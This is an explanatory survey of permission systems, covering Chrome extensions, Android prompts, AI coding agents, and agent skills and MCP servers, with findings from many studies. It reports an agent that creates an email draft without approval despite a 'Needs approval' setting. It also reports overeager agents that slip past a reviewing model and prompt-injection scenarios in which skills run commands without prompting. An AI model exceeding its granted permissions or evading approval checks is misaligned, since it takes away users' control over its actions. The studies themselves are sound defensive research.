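Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested the design on the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 chosen at random. They looked for flaws by hand and built an attack to confirm each one. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, and 27 of these extensions had flaws in the privileged part.

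Isolating content scripts from web pages worked best. Only three of the 100 extensions had vulnerable content scripts, even though developers often inserted untrusted text into a page in a form that could run as code. Because of the isolation, such code ran with the web page's privileges and not the extension's.

Since isolation stopped most attacks from web pages, the division into two parts was rarely needed. To see whether it would have helped, the researchers took 61 extensions with sound content scripts and worked out what an attacker who controlled those scripts could do. In 38% of them, the attacker could send messages that made the privileged part use some or all of its permissions. AdBlock, for example, let its content script name a function for the privileged part to run, so an attacker could have made the privileged part a confused deputy by naming a function that runs any code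 it receives.

The permission lists limited what an attacker could gain from the 27 extensions with flaws in the privileged part. Without permissions, each flaw would have given an attacker all of the browser's privileges. Instead, 12 of the extensions exposed every website the user visited, eight exposed private data such as browsing history or a few sensitive sites, and seven exposed little or nothing. None gave an attacker control of the computer, but the researchers had left out extensions that contained native plugins.

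Of the 50 flaws in privileged parts of extensions, 44 arose because the extension loaded scripts or data over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the same public Wi-Fi could alter them. Banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts embedded in an extension's pages would have prevented 47 of the 50. Carlini and colleagues wanted these bans to be mandatory because 31 extensions had flaws that their developers could have avoided by following two simple, optional practices. Partly because of this study, Google made a policy restricting scripts mandatory for extensions that used new features from Chrome 18 onwards.

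### Extensions that ask for more than they need

A permission list protects users less if developers request more access than their extensions need. *Verified Security for Browser Extensions* (Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson, 2010) surveyed extensions for several browsers and found that many had more privileges than they needed, even in browsers that tried to limit privileges. *EmPoWeb* (2019) cited several other studies with the same result. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, which found that 51% requested overly permissive access.

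*Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) collected nearly 157,000 manifests from the Chrome and Firefox stores and found that 35.2% of the extensions requested broad access to websites. That figure doesn't measure how many requested more access than they needed. A password manager, for example, may need broad access because it has to work on any site with a login page. A manifest shows what access the browser will grant, but someone still has to judge whether the extension's task requires it.

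Chrome's rules for updates may encourage developers to request more permissions than they need. If an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission (Rijo, 2026, *Browser extension permissions*). A developer who requests every permission at the start avoids losing users this way.

### What access to a site leaves open

Even when an extension requests only the permissions it needs, the list tells users little about what it will do. With access to all sites, an extension can read login forms, copy webmail and act on pages where the user is signed in. An ad blocker and an extension that steals passwords can request the same access. BragJack, the extension that took over AI features in five products, needed only two common permissions.

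Supersonic AI, a Chrome extension that offered to write email replies and summaries in Gmail and Outlook, shows that narrower access has the same problem. It had to read the user's mail to do this. Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that when a user pressed "Generate reply", the extension sent the whole email thread to an outside server. Its summary feature also sent messages as soon as the user opened them. In their test, one of these messages contained a LinkedIn verification code, which someone with access to the server could have used to take over the account.

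The researchers classified Supersonic AI as malicious. They considered its server untrustworthy and suspected that its five-star reviews were artificial. The extension had only 26 users, so it probably did little harm. Even an honest assistant with a model on a remote server would have to send the text of an email there to summarise it. The important difference is what the server's owner does with the mail, which the browser cannot control. Barth raised the same problem in 2009 with his example of extensions that record passwords.

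### WebEx and the secret address

Cisco's WebEx extension, which about 20 million people used for online meetings, had a flaw that was partly visible in its manifest. The extension used native messaging to start meetings through a program on the user's computer. In January 2017 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, revealed that the extension would accept commands from any page whose address contained "cwcsf-nativemsg-iframe" followed by a particular long identifier.

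Any website could put the pattern in the address of one of its pages. That page could then make the extension run whatever code the attacker chose, outside the browser's sandbox. Ormandy explains in Help Net Security's *Cisco WebEx extension opens Chrome users to drive-by malware attacks* (2017) that the page could be in a frame, so a visitor to an ordinary-looking site might see no sign of the attack.

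Cisco had not publicised the pattern, but Ormandy noted that anyone could extract it from the extension's manifest. A careful reader would have learned that the extension worked on pages with this odd address, but not that such a page could install malware. The browser had enforced the manifest correctly. The flaw was in how the extension and the local program handled the messages they received, which a manifest does not describe.

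Cisco quickly released a new version that showed a pop-up before accepting commands from sites outside its own WebEx domains. Valsorda (2017), in *How to protect yourself from the WebEx extension*, called this protection "pretty weak" because a user who clicked OK would still get the malware. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical WebEx Extension Vulnerability Allows Code Execution*, April King, a security engineer at Mozilla, objected to the exemption for webex.com because an attacker who found a single cross-site scripting flaw there could still run code on users' computers. SquareX later made the same argument about Comet and perplexity.ai.

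Google and Mozilla removed the extension from their stores until Cisco fixed it properly. Ormandy found more problems in the next version, and Cisco released another version. In July, CERT-EU's *CISCO WebEx Browser Extension Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2017) reported another flaw that let a malicious page run code, and attributed it to "a design defect in the extension".

Other extensions had also let websites use their privileges. *EmPoWeb* analysed the code that extensions use to handle messages from web pages, and identified a good number of extensions that a website could exploit to obtain sensitive information about the user.

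### The extension Google built in

Browser makers do not always apply their permission rules to their own extensions. On 9 July 2024 the developer Luca Casonato reported that Chrome included an extension, Hangout Services, that gave only Google's websites information about the user's computer. In *hangout_services/thunk.js*, Willison (2024) sent the extension a message from a Google page and got back his processor's model and figures for how busy each core was. The same code did nothing on other companies' sites.

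The extension's manifest, in the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, let any google.com page send messages to the extension. It listed six permissions, including ones to monitor the browser's processes, read processor data and capture the screen. When Google's developers built the extension into the browser, they added its identifier to several lists of exceptions. According to the description of this change in Chromium's code review, they also made the processor interface available to the extension in every release of Chrome, not just the developer version.

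Users had little chance of noticing any of this. Chromium's *Component Extensions* explains that built-in extensions do not appear on the browser's extensions page unless someone starts the browser with a special option, and that users cannot disable them. The project regards them as fundamental parts of the browser that happen to be built as extensions.

A Google spokesperson said the company used Hangout Services mainly to adjust video and audio to the computer's performance and to collect crash and performance reports. TechSpot (2024) notes that Edge, Opera and Brave also included the extension because they are built on Chromium, and suggests that Google Meet could have gained an advantage over competitors such as Zoom. Willison was inclined to agree with Casonato that the extension violated the principle that browser makers should not favour their own websites.

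Processor load is not especially sensitive, and neither Willison nor TechSpot reported that a Google site had captured anyone's screen without permission. Google's extension also had much less authority than Comet's built-in extensions, which were missing from the extensions panel too but could run commands. But as far as Willison could tell, the code had been public since October 2013, so for almost eleven years anyone could have read what Google had declared. The discovery still surprised experienced developers, because publishing a manifest in a source repository does not inform users about it.

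### Trusted extensions that change

Users grant permissions to an extension, but the people who control it can change. In December 2024, attackers used a compromised publisher account to release a malicious version of the browser extension made by Cyberhaven, a data security company. Seetharam and colleagues cite this case as a warning that attackers can turn even extensions made for businesses against their users. They also mention a 2024 campaign in which attackers targeted extension developers with phishing messages and used the compromised accounts to distribute malicious updates.

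According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), such attacks were happening by 2017, when attackers compromised eight extensions with more than 4.8 million users in total and used them to steal login credentials. An extension can also become malicious under a new owner. This happened to The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension, after its developer sold it.

Permissions still provide some protection after an attacker takes over an extension. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* argues that the attacker cannot change the manifest and so has only the permissions the extension already had. This is slightly too strong, because someone who controls the publisher's account can upload a new manifest. But if the new manifest adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome will disable the extension until the user agrees, which might expose the attack. Rijo points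 out that updates that change only the code install silently. An attacker therefore gains most by taking over an extension that already has broad access, and a security product may well need such access to work.

Some developers plan the change from the beginning. An extension called "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", which had no connection with the real DeepSeek, was harmless in its first two versions. Version 3.0.1 began contacting an attacker's server while still answering questions through DeepSeek's real service. The developer also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, so almost every line differed from the previous version and a reviewer would have had trouble finding the important changes. The MCP server postmark-mcp also turned harmful in an update, but without the scrambling.

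### Running extensions to see what they do

Since manifests do not describe behaviour, researchers also run extensions and watch what they do. The best-known early system was *Hulk* (2014). Many malicious extensions do nothing until they find a particular kind of page, so Hulk used "HoneyPages", which changed to suit the extension under test. If an extension looked for a password box, the HoneyPage created one, and Hulk recorded what the extension did next. Hulk also triggered the code that each extension had registered to respond to web requests, testing it with a million web addresses.

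The researchers ran 48,332 Chrome extensions through Hulk. Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals many malicious Chrome extensions* reports that 130 were malicious and 4,712 suspicious, some with millions of downloads. Auditing the manifests alone could not have found this behaviour, because the extensions were using permissions that users had already granted.

Such an audit leaves people with a lot of manual review. In a later study, *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) spent 15 minutes on each extension when they checked malicious code by hand. At that rate, reviewing Hulk's 4,712 suspicious extensions would take almost 1,200 hours.

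Hulk's developers acknowledged that it might not create every condition a malicious extension was waiting for. Pantelaios and Kapravelos describe some extensions that avoid detection by waiting three days before downloading their harmful code. Others stay inactive if the user's IP address belongs to a university or if someone opens the browser's developer tools. An extension that downloads code is particularly hard to audit, because the server can send harmless code during the test and something else later.

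### What Manifest V3 changed

Google tried to close this gap with Manifest V3, a new version of the extension format. It announced the format in 2018 and 2019 and added it to a test version of Chrome in December 2020.

| | Manifest V2 | Manifest V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a remote server | Extensions could download and run it | Banned; all code must be in the package |
| Turning text into code while running | Developers could allow it | Banned in the extension's own code |
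| Background part | Could run continuously | Starts when needed, then stops |
| Blocking network requests | The extension's code examined and could block each request | The browser applies rules that the extension supplies |

Google took years to replace the old format. According to Rijo, the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022, and Chrome began disabling existing ones in October 2024. Google removed the last V2 listings from the store on 31 August 2026. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Chrome versions 150 and 151 would remove the remaining workarounds that summer.

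The ban on remote code lets reviewers examine everything an extension will run. Most objections concerned network requests. Under V2, an ad blocker could use its own code to decide whether to block each request, and critics feared that fixed rules would be less effective. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* describes their suspicion that Google had a commercial motive, since ad blockers reduce the number of adverts people see and Google earned an estimated $239.5 billion from advertising in 2025.

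Ad blockers can respond to some new adverts and trackers without sending an update through the store's review, although The Next Web states that they cannot. Google allows each extension up to 330,000 rules in its package and another 30,000 dynamic rules, which the extension can change while running. The limit on packaged rules may also matter less than it seems. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites an analysis of EasyList, a widely used list of blocking rules, which found that typical browsing left about 90% of its resource-blocking rules unused. Even so, an extension that can only supply rules has less freedom than one that can examine each request. Firefox kept the older interface, and the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there.

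The security benefit of this change is also limited. V3 stops most extensions from using the webRequest interface to block traffic, but they can still use it to observe traffic on sites they have access to, which is enough to spy on the user.

To measure V3's effect on malicious extensions, Pantelaios and Kapravelos took 517 known malicious V2 extensions, converted them to V3 with an automatic tool and ran them. Of these, 154 (29.8%) still tried to contact known malicious addresses. The researchers then used a loophole that let an extension insert a file from its own package into a web page, where the file could load an attacker's script from a server. With this change, 290 of the 517 extensions (56%) worked.

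The other 227 may still have been fixable, because the conversion tool could not handle some kinds of extension, whether honest or malicious, and a criminal could rewrite an extension by hand. The paper also reports that V3 removed 87.8% of the programming interfaces associated with malicious behaviour, but this figure seems to be a mistake. In the paper's data, 87.8% is the share of the malicious extensions that used `eval`, a function that runs text as code.

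More recent evidence comes from extensions that attackers wrote for the new format. Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025, three years after the store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, or 2.8% of the sample. The researchers chose a category that they suspected was attracting criminals, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole store. They also did not compare the sample with a similar group from before V3.

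The attackers often did not need anything that V3 had banned. A fake extension called Perplexity Search changed where the browser sent searches, using an ordinary manifest setting that Perplexity's real extension also uses. The browser then sent each question to the attacker's server, which recorded it and forwarded the user to Perplexity's website. The user got a normal answer and had no reason to suspect that anyone else had seen the question.

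Reviewers can also miss malicious code in the package. "Manus AI | Free AI Assistant", part of the same campaign as the fake DeepSeek extension, stayed in the Chrome Web Store for about three months in 2025. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) found that attackers also get around the store's checks by republishing removed extensions under new names.

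## Do permission prompts give users control?

When a store's reviewers miss a malicious extension, the last check is often the user, who decides whether to accept a permission prompt. The CERT workshop concluded that users could not tell which answer to an ActiveX prompt was safe. Researchers later measured how people handle such decisions on Android phones and, more recently, with AI agents.

### What Android users noticed

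In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a page listing the permissions it requested and had to accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether this page informed people. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones. They asked the second group only to find a coupon app and talk through what they were doing, to hide that the study was about security.

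In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the people the researchers watched, 42% did not know that the page listed any.

Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The researchers also asked the interviewees whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To know that an app could not send texts, a user had to know that one of Android's 134 permissions at the time was specifically for sending them, and notice that it was missing from the app's list.

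Three of the interviewees said that they used to read the page but had stopped. This is consistent with habituation, in which people stop responding to a signal they see often and that rarely matters. About 90% of Android apps displayed permission warnings, including many for low-risk abilities such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. Felt and colleagues recommended removing the low-risk warnings because they led people to ignore the rest.

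The page did help a minority. Five of the 25 interviewees paid at least occasional attention to permissions and understood them fairly well, and the researchers hoped that such people could warn others in app reviews. Five interviewees, not all the same ones, could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions, though one of them could not explain any permission correctly.

### Why prompts moved to first use

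Android's designers originally put permission warnings at installation because they expected people who saw too many prompts to start clicking "OK" on all of them. But someone who hasn't used an app yet can't easily tell why it wants their location. iOS, and later Android, instead asked for permission the first time an app tried to use certain kinds of data, when the user might see the reason.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied how apps used their permissions after installation. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their main phone for a week, and recorded 27 million permission requests. During 75% of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

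The researchers also saved screenshots from moments when apps requested sensitive access, such as to location or text messages. They later showed participants the screenshots and asked whether they would have blocked each request. Participants wanted to block 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. They usually objected because the app did not seem to need the data or because the data was private.

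Asking users every time an app requested a sensitive permission was impractical, since this happened about 213 times an hour for each person. Asking only once is also flawed, because a person who lets a map app read their location while they look at the map has not necessarily agreed to let it do so overnight. When Wijesekera and colleagues compared a person's answers about the same app and permission on different occasions, the first answer matched the later one only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when they compared only requests where the app was visible both times or hidden both times. They estimated that asking separately about use while the app is visible and while it is hidden would produce about 29 prompts in the first week and far fewer after that.

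### How agents ask

Agent designers face the same choice between asking too often and assuming too much. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and divided the work into specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy. For example, a user might specify, "Send my passport number only to airlines." A model could turn this into a rule with a list of approved websites, and ordinary code could enforce the rule by checking the destination of each message. If the model had put a fake airline on the list, the code would allow the passport number to be sent there.

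Of the 21 systems, 12 reduced the user's work, mostly by accepting rules in plain language or by predicting them. Twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement, and 11 defined them in a formal language. No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although the phone studies suggest that people often need to.

Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using new accounts and changing one setting at a time.

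| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked, but sometimes approved its own actions | Could not turn off the automatic approval except by blocking the tool or always allowing it |
| Claude Cowork | Asked | Could not withdraw access to a folder within the app; old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that a permission covered | Could not approve actions in advance |
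| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Could not approve or refuse individual actions |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Asked, with optional review by a model | Could not choose which tools the model reviewed |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request to write an email. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting that should have made Claude ask first.

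### When users write the rules

Rules set in advance might spare users most of the prompts while leaving them in charge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

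One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

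| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the smaller difference from the model-reviewed group did not.

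Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the assistant's requests. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

It is unclear why this group approved so much, and Yan did not ask for their reasons. People who chose "never" did not see prompts in that category, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with, but this cannot explain the whole difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask me first", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, the approval rate would have been 54%, against 32% among people who had to approve every action. People who have just written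 a rule may also feel that they have already been careful.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so this feeling was a poor indicator of how much overreach they stopped. The day was simulated and nobody's money or data was at risk, which may have made people more relaxed, and some may simply have wanted the lounge pass.

### Approving almost everything

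Most of the evidence from real work with coding agents comes from Anthropic, which sells one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. These rates do not prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

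A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful.

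Many users avoid the prompts. In data from June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave the agent more autonomy.

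A permanent approval can also cover much more than it appears to. Almost half of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or upload data, so such a rule is almost as broad as approving every command. Someone who only wanted to stop prompts about running tests may have granted the agent a hidden privileged capability.

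### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. It became the default on several plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than a tired person at recognising an obviously dangerous command.

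Auto mode does worse when an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits to files inside the project, which can do serious damage but which auto mode did not send to the reviewing model. The 81% rate probably overstates everyday failures, because ordinary requests are usually clearer.

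Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, in tests it commissioned from an outside firm. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence that auto mode itself stopped the attacks, because only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks.

### Why agents make prompts harder to answer

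Agents ask users to make many more decisions than phone apps do. Wijesekera and colleagues thought 29 prompts a week would be tolerable, but Anthropic says Claude Code can prompt users for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, one in 500 of them is for a dangerous command, and she approves 90% without reading them. Assume that she refuses every dangerous command that she does read. The expected number of dangerous approvals is then

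100 × 1/500 × 0.9 = 0.18 a day

or 45 in a year of 250 working days, out of 50 dangerous requests. To reduce the number to five, she would have to read 90 prompts every day instead of ten.

Now suppose that a filter approves the routine requests and leaves her five prompts a day, and that she reads 90% of them. If the filter recognises 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, five or six of the year's 50 would run without a prompt. She would approve another four or five unread, for a total of about ten. She would read fewer prompts than before, and less than a quarter as many dangerous commands would run, provided that she did read 90% of the remaining prompts.

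Users may not be able to judge a request by reading it, because its effects can depend on other files or later steps. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files. The command follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, so in one project it may remove only files that the developer can easily regenerate, and in another it may remove the source code and its history. If an agent first asks to edit the Makefile and later asks to run `make clean`, both requests can look routine.

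Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Six existing systems allowed harm in 35% to 94% of the tasks. Most of these systems judged the text of the request and command.

The agent also helps word the request. Wijesekera and colleagues cite a study of iPhone prompts in which people granted more requests when the developer had added an explanation. An agent can write a new explanation for every action, and if an attacker has hijacked the agent, the explanation may be false. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the model that reviews actions in auto mode, so that Claude "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". But a person following the agent's work has usually read those explanations. Yan used neutral descriptions written in advance, so a persuasive agent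 might have obtained even more approvals. Answering a prompt carefully also doesn't help if other software can give a different answer, as LayerX's extension did.

### Can rare, specific questions work?

Prompts may still be useful if they are rare and concern something important. Wijesekera and colleagues argued for interrupting people only when a request was likely to surprise them. Auto mode partly follows this idea, because it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

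The best evidence for this defence is that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently read plans, but they may reject them for poor engineering, so the rejections do not show that users would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise good plan. Fewer prompts also helped Anthropic's testers only modestly. Even early in a session, about five in six approved the dangerous command.

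Yan's results are mixed as well. One prompt was for permission to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked the assistant to do. Although the request was specific and the deletion irreversible, it was allowed by 35% of the people who had to review every action, and by 36% of those who saw ten prompts instead of 18. Fewer people allowed a public post announcing that they were travelling (21% and 30%, respectively). Ten prompts in a session of about 11 minutes is still frequent, so the study did not test what people would do if an agent interrupted them once a day.

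Prompts that appear rarely would also have to describe an action's consequences, as Felt and colleagues recommended for Android. For `make clean`, that would mean naming the files it would delete. Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox and recorded what it did. When they gave a model this record, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage, and the model blocked 1% of the harmless versions. They did not test whether people would make better decisions with the same information.

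## How should capabilities be declared and checked?

Users often approve dangerous requests, so it would help if someone else checked an agent's tools before they reached the user. A reviewer at a marketplace or in a company's security team would need an accurate account of what each tool can do. Since 2009, Chrome extensions have had a manifest that gives a partial account, which is dependable because the browser refuses any access the manifest omits. Agent skills and MCP servers also come with declarations, but the agent's software enforces very little of them.

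### What skills and servers declare now

The Agent Skills format has one field that looks like a permission list, `allowed-tools`. The Agent Skills specification defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a skill with `allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Read` lets Claude run git commands and read files without asking, from when the skill is invoked until the user sends the next message. Every other tool stays available under the user's normal settings, so the field doesn't limit the skill to the listed tools.

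The field therefore removes prompts but restricts nothing. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way. Claude Code applies the field even to skills in a repository the user has never marked as trusted, so a developer who downloads someone else's project may also get that person's pre-approvals.

Other software treats the same line differently. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. In Docker's agent, the line can narrow the tools a skill inherits when the skill runs as a separate subagent. Claude Code has a field that removes tools, `disallowed-tools`, but it also lasts only one turn and is not in the shared specification.

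Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers declare more, because each tool has a schema that gives the type of every input, such as text or a number. But an input's type reveals little about what the tool will do with it. In one example in the MCP specification, a database tool accepts a query as text, so a query that counts a company's customers has the same type as one that deletes their records.

A reviewer has to rely on the author's free-text description and four optional annotations to learn what a tool does. The annotations indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it deals with the outside world. If the author leaves them out, the client program is supposed to assume the worst. According to the Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post, many servers omit the annotations, clients vary in how strictly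 they apply the cautious defaults, and no client shows the annotations in its approval prompts.

One kind of declaration in MCP, the tool list, can match an agent's real authority. A server may list only the tools that the caller's access token permits, so a caller with a read-only token might see only the tools for reading.

### What 6,309 skills could do

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared what skills declare with what they can do. They collected 6,309 skills by 2,392 publishers from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, and scanned them in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and labelled the capabilities it found evidence of. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases a model from another company assessed the record of the run.

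| Capability found in the skill's files | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reading passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| At least one capability that the researchers called elevated | 70% |

Most of these skills were probably benign, since only 5.4% received a malicious or suspicious verdict. The researchers also read every file in a random sample of 140 cleared skills and found no missed threats.

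The researchers separately rated each skill's exposure, meaning how serious the consequences of its capabilities could be. Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest levels, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a marketplace that screened only for malicious intent would have passed about four in five of them. Among all the skills, 628 combined access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send data out, the same combination that let a stranger steal mail from the email assistant.

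Few skills declared anything. Of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata, 770 (12.7%) listed any tools in `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities in the skills' files:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated one capability and overstated another | 157 | 20% |
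| Matched | 166 | 22% |

In total, 59% understated what the skill could do and 39% overstated it. Both figures include the 157 skills in the third row. Authors mostly left out shell commands and network access, and mostly overstated file reading. The comparison covered only the five types of capability that can be declared in the field. These don't include reading credentials or environment variables, so a skill that reads the user's passwords could still count as a match.

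Of the two marketplaces, ClawHub had a higher share of skills that declared tools (17.7% versus 9.9% on skillsmp, among skills with readable metadata), but more of its declarations understated what the skill could do (88% versus 31%). Getting more authors to declare tools might therefore not make the declarations more accurate.

An accurate declaration can also be of little help to a reviewer. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 100 of 163 skills declare tools, and 94 of those 100 declare shell access. Because a shell can do so much, these declarations hardly distinguish one skill from another.

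### Why skill authors understate

Developers of phone apps and browser extensions tended to request too much. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. If an Android developer forgot to request camera access, the camera did not work and the developer noticed during testing, while an unnecessary permission broke nothing. A skill still works if its author leaves a tool out of the declaration, because the agent can use the tool anyway. The explanation is convincing, although the researchers did not test it against a skill format that enforces its declarations.

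The label "understated" may also be unfair to some authors. An author might pre-approve file reading but leave out the shell so that the user is asked about each command, which is how the specification intends the field to be used. The study would still count that skill as understated if its files contained a shell command. The 59% figure therefore shows that the field describes skills poorly, but not that most of these authors were careless or dishonest.

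Overstatement has a more direct effect because it removes prompts. Suppose a skill for tidying meeting notes only needs to read and edit text, but its author copied a line from another skill that pre-approves the shell. If the notes contain a prompt injection, the agent could run the attacker's command without asking. Users refuse few prompts, but here the user would have no chance to refuse. Many of the 304 overstated declarations are probably less serious, since file reading was the most common excess. Organisations that use Claude Code can avoid the problem with a setting that ignores pre-approvals in personal and project skills.

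### Reading the files and running the skill

The study also shows how much a reviewer can miss by using only one method of inspection.

| Flagged for risk by | Skills |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 |
| Reading the files only | 1,653 |
| Running the skill only | 708 |
| Either method | 3,339 |

The two methods agreed on only 29% of the skills that either one flagged, and on just 11 of 336 for malicious intent.

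The two methods gave different results partly because they can detect different things. Reading the files showed that 703 skills relied on unvetted outside components, a risk that running the skills revealed only once. Running the skills was better at finding problems that spread beyond the component where they began, flagging 730 skills compared with 526 from reading the files.

A single run also uses only part of a skill. Half the skills could run shell commands, but the agent was recorded using the shell tool for only 8% of them. Some contained a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because no other file in the skill mentioned it. Hulk's developers had the same difficulty with browser extensions that acted only under particular conditions.

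It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many risky skills both methods missed, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. Reading flagged 2,631 skills and running flagged 1,686. If both methods looked for the same risks and made independent errors, the total number of risky skills would be about

2,631 × 1,686 / 978 ≈ 4,536

which would mean that both missed about 1,200. But Pandey and colleagues argue against that assumption, because which method finds more depends on the type of risk. Nobody knows how many they missed.

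The study has other weaknesses. Models produced the labels, and when the researchers scanned 89 skills again, only 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Three of its five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner. The company has not released the scan reports.

The sample was not random either. The researchers left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, and one publisher supplied 266 of the 6,309 skills. They ran most skills only once and did not run the agent without the skill for comparison. In a smaller group with this comparison, the agent used a shell and read environment variables every time even without the skill, so either action is poor evidence about the skill. The most dependable result is that 770 of 6,061 skills declared tools, because the researchers could count that without a model's judgement.

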